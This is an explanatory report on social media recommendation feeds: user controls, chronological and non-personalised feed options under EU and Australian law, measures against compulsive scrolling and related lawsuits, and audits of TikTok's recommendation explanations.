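Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. People who checked posts from 14 of these feeds for the researchers found that 70% were relevant, 16% were not, and 7% were ones the user had asked to exclude. Several participants said they had discovered things they would otherwise have missed. One was glad to be able to like a post without worrying about how that would affect future recommendations, because Bonsai doesn't learn from an individual's likes.

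The feed builder doesn't learn from anything else users do, so they have to maintain their feeds themselves. Of the 15 participants, four worked on their feeds and thought it was worth the effort, five were content with roughly what they got at first, and six were disappointed with their first feed and either built another or gave up. One participant summed up the difficulty: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control". The participants were also unusually promising users, since 14 were academics and all had volunteered to try a new feed builder.

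Only five of the 15 had used any custom feed before. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Compass* that only a small fraction of people build one on platforms that allow it. Choosing someone else's feed is much easier, but it means trusting that person's judgement and relying on them to keep the server running. An outside feed may also be worse at guessing what people like, because it lacks the platform's records of their behaviour. Bonsai's design would be too slow and expensive for a large platform, since a language model reads every candidate post.

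### Getting people to use them

Some people don't use controls because they don't know about them. In a survey of American YouTube users by Liu and colleagues, 44% had never heard of the "not interested" button and about 65% had never heard of "don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about a given button and had received unwanted recommendations, more than 80% had used it. On TikTok, "not interested" is in the share menu or behind a long press, where few people would think to look.

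Putting a feedback button one click away can get people to give more feedback. Mozilla's volunteers gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos with the one-click button, compared with 37 times with only YouTube's own controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few very active people made it too uncertain. Among people who had given feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23, and that difference was significant. People with the extra button didn't watch less.

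Tech and Social Cohesion cites the CTRL-Rec study as evidence that people will bother to use good controls. But the researchers recruited the study's 19 participants to try the system, so we can't infer much from their satisfaction about how many other people would look for it or still use it a month later.

Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, deals with forgetfulness more directly by asking people about their preferences while they watch. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may suggest avoiding such clips. It then imitates the behaviour of a person with those preferences so that YouTube's algorithm learns them, and also adds and removes videos itself. This changes the record of behaviour that YouTube learns from, which gets round the problem of other behaviour outweighing the press of a button.

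Barua and colleagues spent ten days comparing Compass, which prompts people to refine their preferences, with a version that users had to start themselves. The 15 participants refined their preferences 11.5 times on average with Compass and 0.14 times without its prompts. Several people without the prompts forgot the system was there. Videos people wanted to see made up 49% of the Compass feeds and 20% of the others. The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the gap in use is very large.

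### Should people get what they ask for?

The best argument for controls is that nobody has to decide what is good for everyone. A platform that demotes hostility has to define it, and one that ranks by bridging has to choose which groups to bridge. With controls, someone who enjoys fierce political arguments can see them while her neighbour avoids them, and either can undo a mistake. But the company still decides which controls to offer. Participants in Kolluri's study asked for values related to wealth and to queer identity, which were missing even from the library of 78 values.

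People may also ask for things that harm them. A gambler can request betting tips, and a teenager with an eating disorder can turn fitness videos up to the maximum. An engagement-based feed might show them the same content even if they never asked for it, so a control doesn't necessarily make things worse. But it lets the company excuse the harm by saying that users chose what they saw.

Political requests raise the echo-chamber problem that appeared when Milli's team ranked tweets by what people wanted. One Bonsai user asked for neutral sources and said "a bit of liberal bias is ok", but wanted no conservative outlets. Another felt uncomfortable writing such rules, but admitted that their ordinary feed was an echo chamber too. Controls also protect only the people who use them. If a man asks for furious posts about immigrants, his neighbours may be unhappy with the feed's effect on him,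 even if he likes it.

A platform could reduce these risks by treating requests to see less of something differently from requests to see more. If someone asks for no gambling videos, the platform can let that request override their clicks until they cancel it, since at worst they will probably miss some videos they would have liked. A request for more can remain one term in the ranking score, subject to the usual limits on harmful posts. Requests to see less of political opponents are a harder case, because some of the harm falls on other people.

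The law could also require controls to work. Tech and Social Cohesion quotes a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that would require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to make recommendations consistent with the preferences people express. This would be a stronger duty than just providing a button. But most people will probably never change their settings, so a company that offers excellent controls is still responsible for its default feed.

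## Offering a feed without personalisation

Most people keep whichever feed an app opens with, so critics often ask for one that doesn't depend on predictions about the reader. European law already requires the largest platforms to offer such a feed, and in November 2026 Australia passed a law intended to let people make one their default. Experiments suggest that switching to such a feed can change what people see and how long they stay, but may do little to undo the effects of their previous feed.

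### What can replace a personalised ranking

"Turning off the algorithm" can mean several things. One is switching to the chronological feed that auditors use as a baseline, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. A followed-accounts feed draws on the same posts, but the platform may order them however it likes, including by predicted engagement. A non-profiled feed can include posts from anybody, as long as the ranking ignores the profile that the platform has built from the reader's data and behaviour. It might rank posts by popularity or editors' choices, for example. A chronological feed usually counts as non-profiled too, because it uses the reader's own choice of accounts and doesn't predict anything about her.

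Chronological feeds favour accounts that post often and hide people who seldom post. Suppose the accounts a woman follows publish 300 posts a day, spread evenly, and she reads the latest 25 whenever she opens the app. Those 25 cover the past two hours. A friend's one daily post has about an 8% chance of being among them, while a shop that repeats one advertisement every two hours will always appear. She can unfollow the shop, but she will still miss whatever her friend posts overnight. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, warns that chronological feeds "can reward spammer behavior".

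*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared chronological and algorithmic feeds for several hundred American users of X in 2023. The median post had 40 likes in the chronological feeds and 933 in the algorithmic ones. News outlets, which tend to post many times a day, wrote 27% of the chronological posts and 11% of the algorithmic ones. Whether users consider the extra news an improvement may depend on what they use X for.

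Turning off the ranking also turns off whatever the platform had built into it to demote misleading or hostile posts.

A feed of followed accounts can avoid some of these problems, because the platform can move the friend's post up and show the advertisement only once. But if the platform orders the posts by predicted engagement, a woman who chose this feed to escape angry posts may still find that the angriest posts from accounts she follows appear first.

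Ranking by popularity suits services such as TikTok, where people can watch for hours without following anyone. But popularity still measures engagement, only by other people rather than the viewer. A post that provokes thousands of furious replies could rank highly, fake accounts can inflate the count, and people who have unusual interests or speak a less common language will find little that suits them.

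Such a feed helps against manipulation. Without a profile, the shopping app in the earlier example couldn't learn that a particular customer buys on impulse after midnight, though it could still learn that people in general do. A video app couldn't detect that a teenager lingers over dieting videos and show her more of them, but she would still see them if they were popular.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

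*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports the largest test of a chronological feed, run around the 2020 American presidential election. The researchers worked with Meta to replace the usual feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

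People with the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms. On both, they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from politically moderate friends. After three months, the researchers detected no change in their views on political issues, their affective polarisation or their knowledge of politics.

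These results count against the idea that switching off the ranking would quickly calm politics. But people's minds may be hard to change during an election campaign, and the control group may have had a better feed than usual. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had changed its ranking during the study to limit misinformation.

The experiment also measured only the effects of taking a ranked feed away. Nearly everyone in it had used one for years, so it could not show how that use had already affected them.

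### Switching the algorithm on

Gauthier and his co-authors could test switching in both directions without help from X, because the platform let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a small sum to keep to it for about seven weeks.

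About 85% of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and those who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
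| Political priorities that match Republican ones | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. In the second row, issues such as inflation, immigration and crime made up 42.5% of people's priorities with the algorithm and 37.8% without it.

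Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events. That would take somebody from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The change is small for one person, but X has enough users for it to matter in a close election if it also affected votes, which the researchers did not measure.

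Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people said they supported. Seven weeks may be long enough to change someone's opinion about a prosecution in the news, but too short to change a party allegiance held for twenty years. Life satisfaction didn't change either, so the experiment doesn't support the hope that people feel better after leaving the algorithmic feed.

The shift to the right reflects what X promoted at the time. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same in both. Posts from political activists on both sides also took up more of the algorithmic feeds. Another platform's ranking could favour the left, or neither side. Most of the change in opinions seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

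### Why opting out late may not help

The study found no shift back to the left among people who switched the algorithm off, and a small sample probably doesn't explain this. About 3,800 people started on the algorithmic feed, three times as many as started on the chronological one, so an effect would have been easier to detect in that group.

The most likely explanation is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Those who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a follow lasts until the user removes it. To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of both groups at the end of the study. The feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts, or roughly 24 in every 100 instead of 15. No such difference had existed before the experiment.

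Suppose a man uses the algorithmic feed for three years and follows 40 commentators it showed him. If he then switches to the chronological feed, he will still see their posts, and since many of them post all day, they may take up more of his screen than before.

This would also help explain the result from Facebook and Instagram, whose users kept the friends and pages they had added. People who leave a platform also stop seeing posts from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may be why paying people to leave did reduce polarisation.

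Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people who had already chosen the chronological feed react more strongly to an algorithm than other people do. They were a little older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest, and may have cared more about controlling what they saw. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other traits they had measured, but they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. The seven-week study also couldn't show whether people who leave the algorithm gradually unfollow the accounts it led them to.

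If the followed accounts are the cause, a platform could make a late opt-out more useful by listing the accounts a person found through recommendations and asking which ones to keep. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Offering the choice when somebody joins would only partly avoid the problem. A new user follows nobody, so her chronological feed is empty and the platform will suggest accounts to follow. Those suggestions are recommendations too, and their effects may last. In the podcast experiment described earlier, changing the order of a single list at sign-up affected what students listened to for weeks afterwards. A regulator who wants people to have a feed free of the platform's influence should therefore look at the suggested accounts as well as the feed.

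### The European rule

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires designated platforms and search engines to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that is not based on profiling. The European Commission designates services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, including shops such as Amazon and Zalando as well as social networks. The Act uses the definition of profiling from the EU's data protection rules, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour.

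Article 38 doesn't require the option to be chronological or the default, so companies met it in different ways when the duty began for the first platforms in August 2023. TikTok let Europeans replace its personalised feed with videos that were popular in their area and around the world, which meant they still saw videos from strangers. Meta let them limit short videos on Facebook and Instagram to accounts they followed, newest first.

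A right to another feed does little good if people can't find it. According to analysts cited in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026), platforms got around the European rule partly by making the option hard to find. Article 27 of the Act requires platforms that offer several ranking options to let people reach the choice directly and easily from the place where the ranked items appear.

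A user's choice of feed may also not last. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the personalised feed after they had chosen one without personalisation. Someone who opens an app ten times a day and needs three taps to change the feed each time would need nearly 11,000 taps a year. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach for Dutch users, and to preserve it when they moved to another part of the app or restarted it. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

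The judgment was preliminary, made quickly because a Dutch general election was four weeks away, and Meta said it would appeal. It bound only Meta, and only in the Netherlands. But the court's reasoning would apply to any platform the Act covers, because the court treated the automatic return as undermining a choice the law guarantees.

### Australia's "My Feed, My Way"

Australia's government has tried from the start to make users' choice of feed last. In September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised people over 16 a "genuine and enduring choice" about their feeds, according to the Associated Press' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026). People under 16 are not allowed to have accounts on the largest platforms.

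*My feed, My Way* (2026), the Prime Minister of Australia's announcement of the government's plan, says that platforms will have to send new and existing users a notification offering a choice between two default feeds, one with personalised recommendations and one showing only the friends and creators they follow. The communications minister, Anika Wells, added that platforms would have to respect the choice.

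Parliament passed the law containing these plans, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). The law also requires online services, including games and chatbots, to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. To get it through the Senate, the government accepted a Greens amendment that raised the maximum penalty from about A$109 million to either that amount or 5% of a company's global revenue, whichever is larger. A company with A$100 billion in revenue could be fined up to A$5 billion, though a court would decide the actual sum.

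According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the law leaves it to the minister to make rules on which services must offer the choice of feed and how the controls work, and the government has been consulting on them. The wider duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition, so Australians may not see the new notification until late 2027.

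The rules will have to settle several details. The government's description specifies whose posts appear in the second feed but not their order, so a platform might still rank them by predicted engagement. Choosing that feed doesn't by itself stop the company from collecting data about the person. The announcement also doesn't specify what happens if someone closes the notification without answering, which many people will probably do.

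The law may not last, either. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The American ambassador also warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. These objections are stronger against the duty to prevent harm than against the choice of feed, which lets people decide for themselves and doesn't require platforms to remove anything.

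Some supporters expect too much of the option to choose a feed without personalisation. In Scimex's *Proposed 'My feed, my way' laws* (2026), a collection of experts' reactions, the public health researcher Brooke Nickel welcomes it as a way to protect people from repeated exposure to misleading health claims. It could protect people who see such claims mainly from accounts they don't follow, but someone who follows sellers of unproven supplements will keep seeing their posts, and perhaps see more of them.

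### Who decides for people who never choose

A law can give people a choice of feed in three ways. With an opt-out, they get personalised recommendations unless they refuse them, as on most European platforms. With an opt-in, they get an unpersonalised feed unless they ask for personalised recommendations. With a forced choice, the app asks them to choose, with neither feed preselected. Australia's plan resembles a forced choice, although journalists and experts often call it an opt-out.

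Suppose that, of 100 users, 25 firmly want recommendations, 25 firmly want only the accounts they follow, and 50 would never look for the setting. An opt-out gives 75 of them the personalised feed and an opt-in gives it to 25, even though their preferences are the same in both cases. With a forced choice, the result depends on how the other 50 answer.

Most of the experts Pearlman describes would have preferred an opt-in, but thought it would be more divisive and provoke a fierce reaction from the companies. An opt-in would also be the most expensive option for platforms, because people use unranked feeds much less. It would also impose a feed with faults on people who had never asked for it, including new users who follow nobody.

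Nobody knows how many Australians will choose a feed without personalisation. Ellese Ferdinands, a social media specialist at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that she expected many to do so, citing trends such as "scroll-free Sundays". Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, was less sure, because years of default settings have made people passive. Taking a day off from scrolling is weak evidence that people will permanently change a setting, but asking everyone directly should overcome at least some of the passivity.

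The best available figure is probably the 24% of X users who were already using the chronological feed in 2023. It comes from members of a survey panel who used X at least several times a month, so they may not be typical. X also made switching easy by offering the two feeds as tabs, so the share would probably be lower on a platform that hides the option in its settings. Requiring users to choose might produce a higher share, since it would also reach people who have never thought about which feed they want. No comparable figures seem to be public for the options that platforms offer under Article 38.

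Even when users are forced to choose, the company can influence their answer. "Would you like posts picked for you?" and "May we use your behaviour to pick posts for you?" describe the same feed, but the first will probably get more people to say yes. The company could also get more people to say yes by making that button large and bright, or by repeating the question every week to those who said no. Australia's rules could prevent much of this by setting the wording and layout of the question and limiting how often a platform may repeat it.

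A more basic problem is that both options may be poor. Someone who likes discovering new musicians but is tired of angry strangers has to put up with the strangers or turn off personalisation and lose the musicians. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's guide instead proposes a default ranking designed for people's long-term benefit, using evidence such as surveys and stated preferences. It recommends a non-personalised default only for minors, and only where the platform doesn't know enough about what benefits them in the long term.

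That proposal would help more people than an off switch, provided somebody can check whether the ranking benefits them. An off switch is much easier to check, because an inspector can select the non-personalised feed and see whether it is still selected the next day. It also protects people who don't trust the company's idea of their long-term benefit. The two measures work well together, because the people who keep the personalised feed, who may well be the majority, need it to be better.

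Australia could at least find out how many people want each feed. The government's September draft of the Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* would let the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, order platforms to report on how well their safety measures work. If the final law keeps that power, the Commissioner could ask how many people chose each feed, how many closed the notification, and how many had switched back six months later.

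## Reducing compulsive use

Someone who switches to a feed without personalisation can still scroll until two in the morning, because the app keeps loading posts however it ranks them. How long people scroll depends partly on how easily they can stop. Designers know several ways to make stopping easier, and in 2026 regulators and courts began pressing companies to use them.

### How apps remove the stopping points

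People notice the time and ask themselves whether they want to go on when they reach the last page of a newspaper or the closing credits of a television programme. Endless scrolling removes this kind of stopping point by loading more posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, so stopping takes more effort than continuing. Notifications give people who have already stopped a reason to open the app again.

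Recommendations make features like autoplay more powerful. Few people would keep watching if autoplay picked the next video at random, and fewer people watch a good recommendation if they have to look for it. Suppose a viewer with neither autoplay nor good recommendations has a 20% chance of stopping after each clip, and that each of the two halves that chance. The average number of clips watched is 1 divided by the chance of stopping, so it is 5 with neither, 10 with one and 20 with both.

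| Set-up | Chance of stopping after each clip | Average clips watched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips, tap to play | 20% | 5 |
| Good recommendations, tap to play | 10% | 10 |
| Ordinary clips, autoplay | 10% | 10 |
| Good recommendations, autoplay | 5% | 20 |

Either feature alone adds five clips, but the two together add 15, so removing one of them takes away ten. In a case like this, it makes little sense to ask what share of the extra viewing is due to the recommendations.

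In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) surveyed 120 American YouTube users, who said that autoplay and recommendations made them feel less in control, while search and playlists made them feel more in control.

### Ways to put the stopping points back

Most of the remedies restore a moment of choice or let people choose in advance. They differ mainly in how easily people can bypass them.

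| Measure | What it does | How people get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay off | The next video waits for a tap | Tapping |
| An end to the feed | The app stops loading posts at some point | Asking for more, if the app allows it |
| Break prompt | A message appears after a set time | Swiping it away |
| Self-set limit | The app closes after the daily time the person chose | Extending the limit, unless the design prevents it |
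| Quiet hours | The app mutes notifications or shuts at night | Using another app |

In 2018, Instagram began telling people when they had seen every recent post from the accounts they followed, which gave the feed a kind of ending. Two years later it started placing recommended posts below that message, so people could still see where the posts from those accounts ended, but the feed continued past that point.

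### Limits people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested self-set time limits with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use the app to set a daily limit for each. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so nobody could raise that day's limit while scrolling. Some people who reached a limit could extend it, in most cases after a wait, and others could not.

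People who had the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day on these services over 12 weeks, a 16% reduction, even though nobody was paid to set limits. A person with perfect self-control would have no reason to restrict her own future choices, so the researchers took the use of voluntary limits as evidence that many people use their phones more than they want to.

They also paid another group to cut down for three weeks, and that group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. So using social media today seems to make people use it more tomorrow, which economists call a habit.

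Allcott and his co-authors then estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 46 minutes a day for a person who spends two and a half hours on these services. They fitted a mathematical model to several measurements, including how much people valued an offer of payment to use their phones less. People with self-control problems would value such an offer for the help as well as the money. The limits reduced use by roughly half the estimated 31%, so much of the problem remained even with a tool that people chose to use.

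The 31% is a share of time, so it doesn't mean that 31% of users are addicted. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions, and the data came from people who agreed to install a tracking app during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many had little else to do.

Smaller trials have had conflicting results on whether limits improve people's lives. In *Smartphone screen time reduction improves mental health*, Pieh, Humer and colleagues (2025) asked some of 111 students to keep their phone use under two hours a day for three weeks. Those students reported less stress and depression and better sleep, but their use climbed back quickly afterwards. In *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) limited students to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The students moved to messaging apps, spent as much time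 on their devices as before, and were no happier and did no better in their studies. The results may differ because the first trial limited use of the whole phone, which left students no other app to move to.

### What people dismiss, and what lasts

Break prompts have the worst record. TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024) reports that in the company's own tests, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Instagram's "take a break" reminder did little better at first, because very few teenagers turned it on. Instagram made it the default for them in 2024, but they can swipe the message away (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, 2026).

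An interruption may work better before a session than during one. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 people who used an app that makes them wait briefly when they open apps such as Instagram, then asks whether they want to continue. They chose not to 36% of the time. After six weeks, they were also trying to open those apps 37% less often than in the first week. A further experiment suggested that the option to back out had more effect than the wait.

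These people had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, whereas the teenagers on TikTok hadn't asked for a limit. Motivation may explain the difference in results as much as design does. The study of 280 people also had no control group, and enthusiasm for a new tool might have changed their habits for a while anyway.

Turning off autoplay can reduce viewing without relying on people to obey a message. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) had some of 76 Netflix users turn it off, and they watched about 20 minutes less per day than the others. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having, though. It may be useful, for example, to a parent who is cooking dinner while a child watches cartoons.

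Silencing notifications completely can backfire. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) found that people who received notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and in better control of their phones. People who received none got few of these benefits and became more anxious about what they were missing. Delivering non-urgent notifications a few times a day is probably a better default than constant interruption or silence.

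The longest-lasting effect in these trials came from limits that people chose calmly and couldn't easily undo in the moment. This fits the model of impulsive and reflective selves described earlier, because prompts only work if people stop to reflect while they are acting on impulse.

### Meta's limits for teenagers

A much larger trial of these measures is about to begin. In August 2026 Meta settled with most American states, which had accused it of designing addictive features and misleading the public about their safety. Meta denied the allegations. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

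Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the new rules for Americans under 18, most of which must stay in place for ten years:

- Facebook and Instagram together allow two hours a day, and a teenager needs a parent's permission to turn the limit off.
- Both apps close between midnight and 6 a.m., and most notifications are silent from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m.
- Prompts appear after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and when the day's total reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
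- Teenagers can turn off autoplay or choose a feed without personalised recommendations, and parents can make either one compulsory.

The two-hour limit and the night-time closure, which both exempt private messages, are the most promising of these measures because they apply by default and teenagers can't dismiss them. The prompts will probably do less, given TikTok's experience. Autoplay stays on unless somebody turns it off, and the settlement doesn't address endless scrolling, as Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix.

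Teenagers may also spend the saved time on another app, as Meta itself argues. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar restrictions and paying matching sums. If its rivals are bound by similar rules, Meta must tighten its daily limit and lengthen the night-time closure. Meta gains if its competitors face the same limits, but the students who switched to messaging apps lend its argument some support.

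### What the European Commission wants changed

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act on the largest platforms, has gone further than the American settlement in objecting to the feed itself. Article 34 of the Act requires these platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective steps against those risks. In 2026 the Commission issued several sets of preliminary findings under the Act, which are formal accusations that a company can answer before the Commission makes a final decision. That decision may include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue.

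The first came on 6 February, when the Commission found that TikTok puts people into "autopilot mode" by constantly "rewarding" them with new videos, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Commission objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. In its announcement, it suggested that TikTok disable endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. Its owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the largest possible fine would be around $11 billion.

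On 10 July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram after a two-year investigation. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) names the same four features. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and endless scrolling. Meta could be fined up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU*, 2026).

On 6 November the European Commission turned to what TikTok recommends. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more videos like those they have watched. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the concern is sequences of videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. A video that is harmless on its own may do harm when it follows many similar ones.

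Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that the European Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences, stop relying on viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to reach. TikTok called the Commission's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it already gives users direct control.

The Commission considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective. It worked quite well in Kaplan's experiments, but those accounts pressed it every time. If the button works only for people who use it constantly, it will do little for the average teenager.

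Ceasing to use viewing time as a signal would be a much bigger change. TikTok would have to rely more on likes, shares, searches and survey answers, which many viewers rarely provide, and on what its most active users do. It would also need another defence against misleading titles, the problem that led YouTube to adopt watch time. But when someone can't stop watching, the recommender learns from her viewing time, which is the signal she is least able to control.

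All of these findings are still preliminary, and no final decision appears to have followed in either company's case.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health struggles. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

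The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed on 7 July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube followed on 13 July. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but it is one jury's decision about one person, and a higher court may still reverse it. A second Los Angeles case, over features including endless scrolling, reached jury selection in October. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that the companies settled it before a jury could decide.

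Meta's defence is that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". This is a reasonable objection to any claim that Instagram alone made someone ill. It is a weaker objection to the jury's finding that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, because a substantial factor need not be the only one. YouTube argued that it isn't a social media platform. That may affect whether a particular law applies, but the Netflix experiment suggests that autoplay works the same way on a video service.

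### Is it addiction?

People on both sides of these cases use "addiction" to mean different things. Allcott and his co-authors call a product addictive if it forms habits and people use it more than they would like. A clinician would also look for serious harm, such as failing at school or giving up friendships, and an inability to stop despite that harm. The World Health Organization's list of diseases includes gaming disorder but has no separate diagnosis for social media.

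Social media addiction seems fairly rare by the clinical standard. Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, surveyed 380 American adults who used Instagram. About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. The researchers also found that encouraging people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. Calling every habit an addiction may therefore make habits harder to break.

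That result doesn't show that the companies are blameless. Two per cent of a billion users is 20 million people, and a survey of adults doesn't measure how many 13-year-olds are in trouble. A company can also waste a great deal of people's time without making any of them ill. The economists' meaning of the word is enough to justify turning off autoplay by default, because a contented viewer would only have to tap once per video. Shutting a person out of an app is a greater restriction and needs evidence of more serious harm.

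### The feed or the interface around it

The lawsuits focus on the interface partly for legal reasons. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, shields platforms from responsibility for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on endless scrolling and autoplay, and the defendants repeatedly objected when questions came close to the content. So the trial's emphasis on these features doesn't prove that they do more harm than the recommendations.

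The best evidence that ranking affects use on its own comes from the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which people spent less time on the same endless feed when it was chronological. In the Netflix trial, removing autoplay without changing the recommendations also reduced viewing. The services are too different to tell from these results which change has more effect. A platform could find out by randomly assigning users to a chronological feed, a feed with stopping points, a feed with both, or one with neither.

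Even then, measuring time would miss part of the harm. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips that limiting teenagers to two hours was like limiting them to "two hours of alcohol or two hours of cigarettes". The comparison is too strong for most of what teenagers watch, which is harmless. But a girl whose feed consists of extreme diets could still watch about 240 thirty-second videos a day under a two-hour limit, and only a change in the recommendations would change what she sees.

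## Disclosing how the system works and testing its lasting effects

If a platform promises to show a girl fewer extreme diets, her parents have no good way to check, because even if they watch her feed for an evening, they won't know what she would have seen without the change. Companies can disclose three kinds of information to help. An explanation beside a video lets a user check the reason for one recommendation. Published signals, weights and demotion rules let anybody compare what a company says it values with what its ranking rewards. Data on what people saw let researchers measure the results. To find out how a feed affects people over a year, somebody also has to run an experiment.

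### "Why am I seeing this?"

TikTok attaches explanations to some of the videos it recommends. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked these explanations using scripted accounts. Because the researchers knew everything the accounts had done, they could tell whether each explanation was true, and many were false. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never written a comment.

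Such errors may arise because a ranking model combines so many inputs into one number that no short list of reasons can explain the result. A company may then pick stock phrases that sound plausible. TikTok may also have improved its explanations since the audit.

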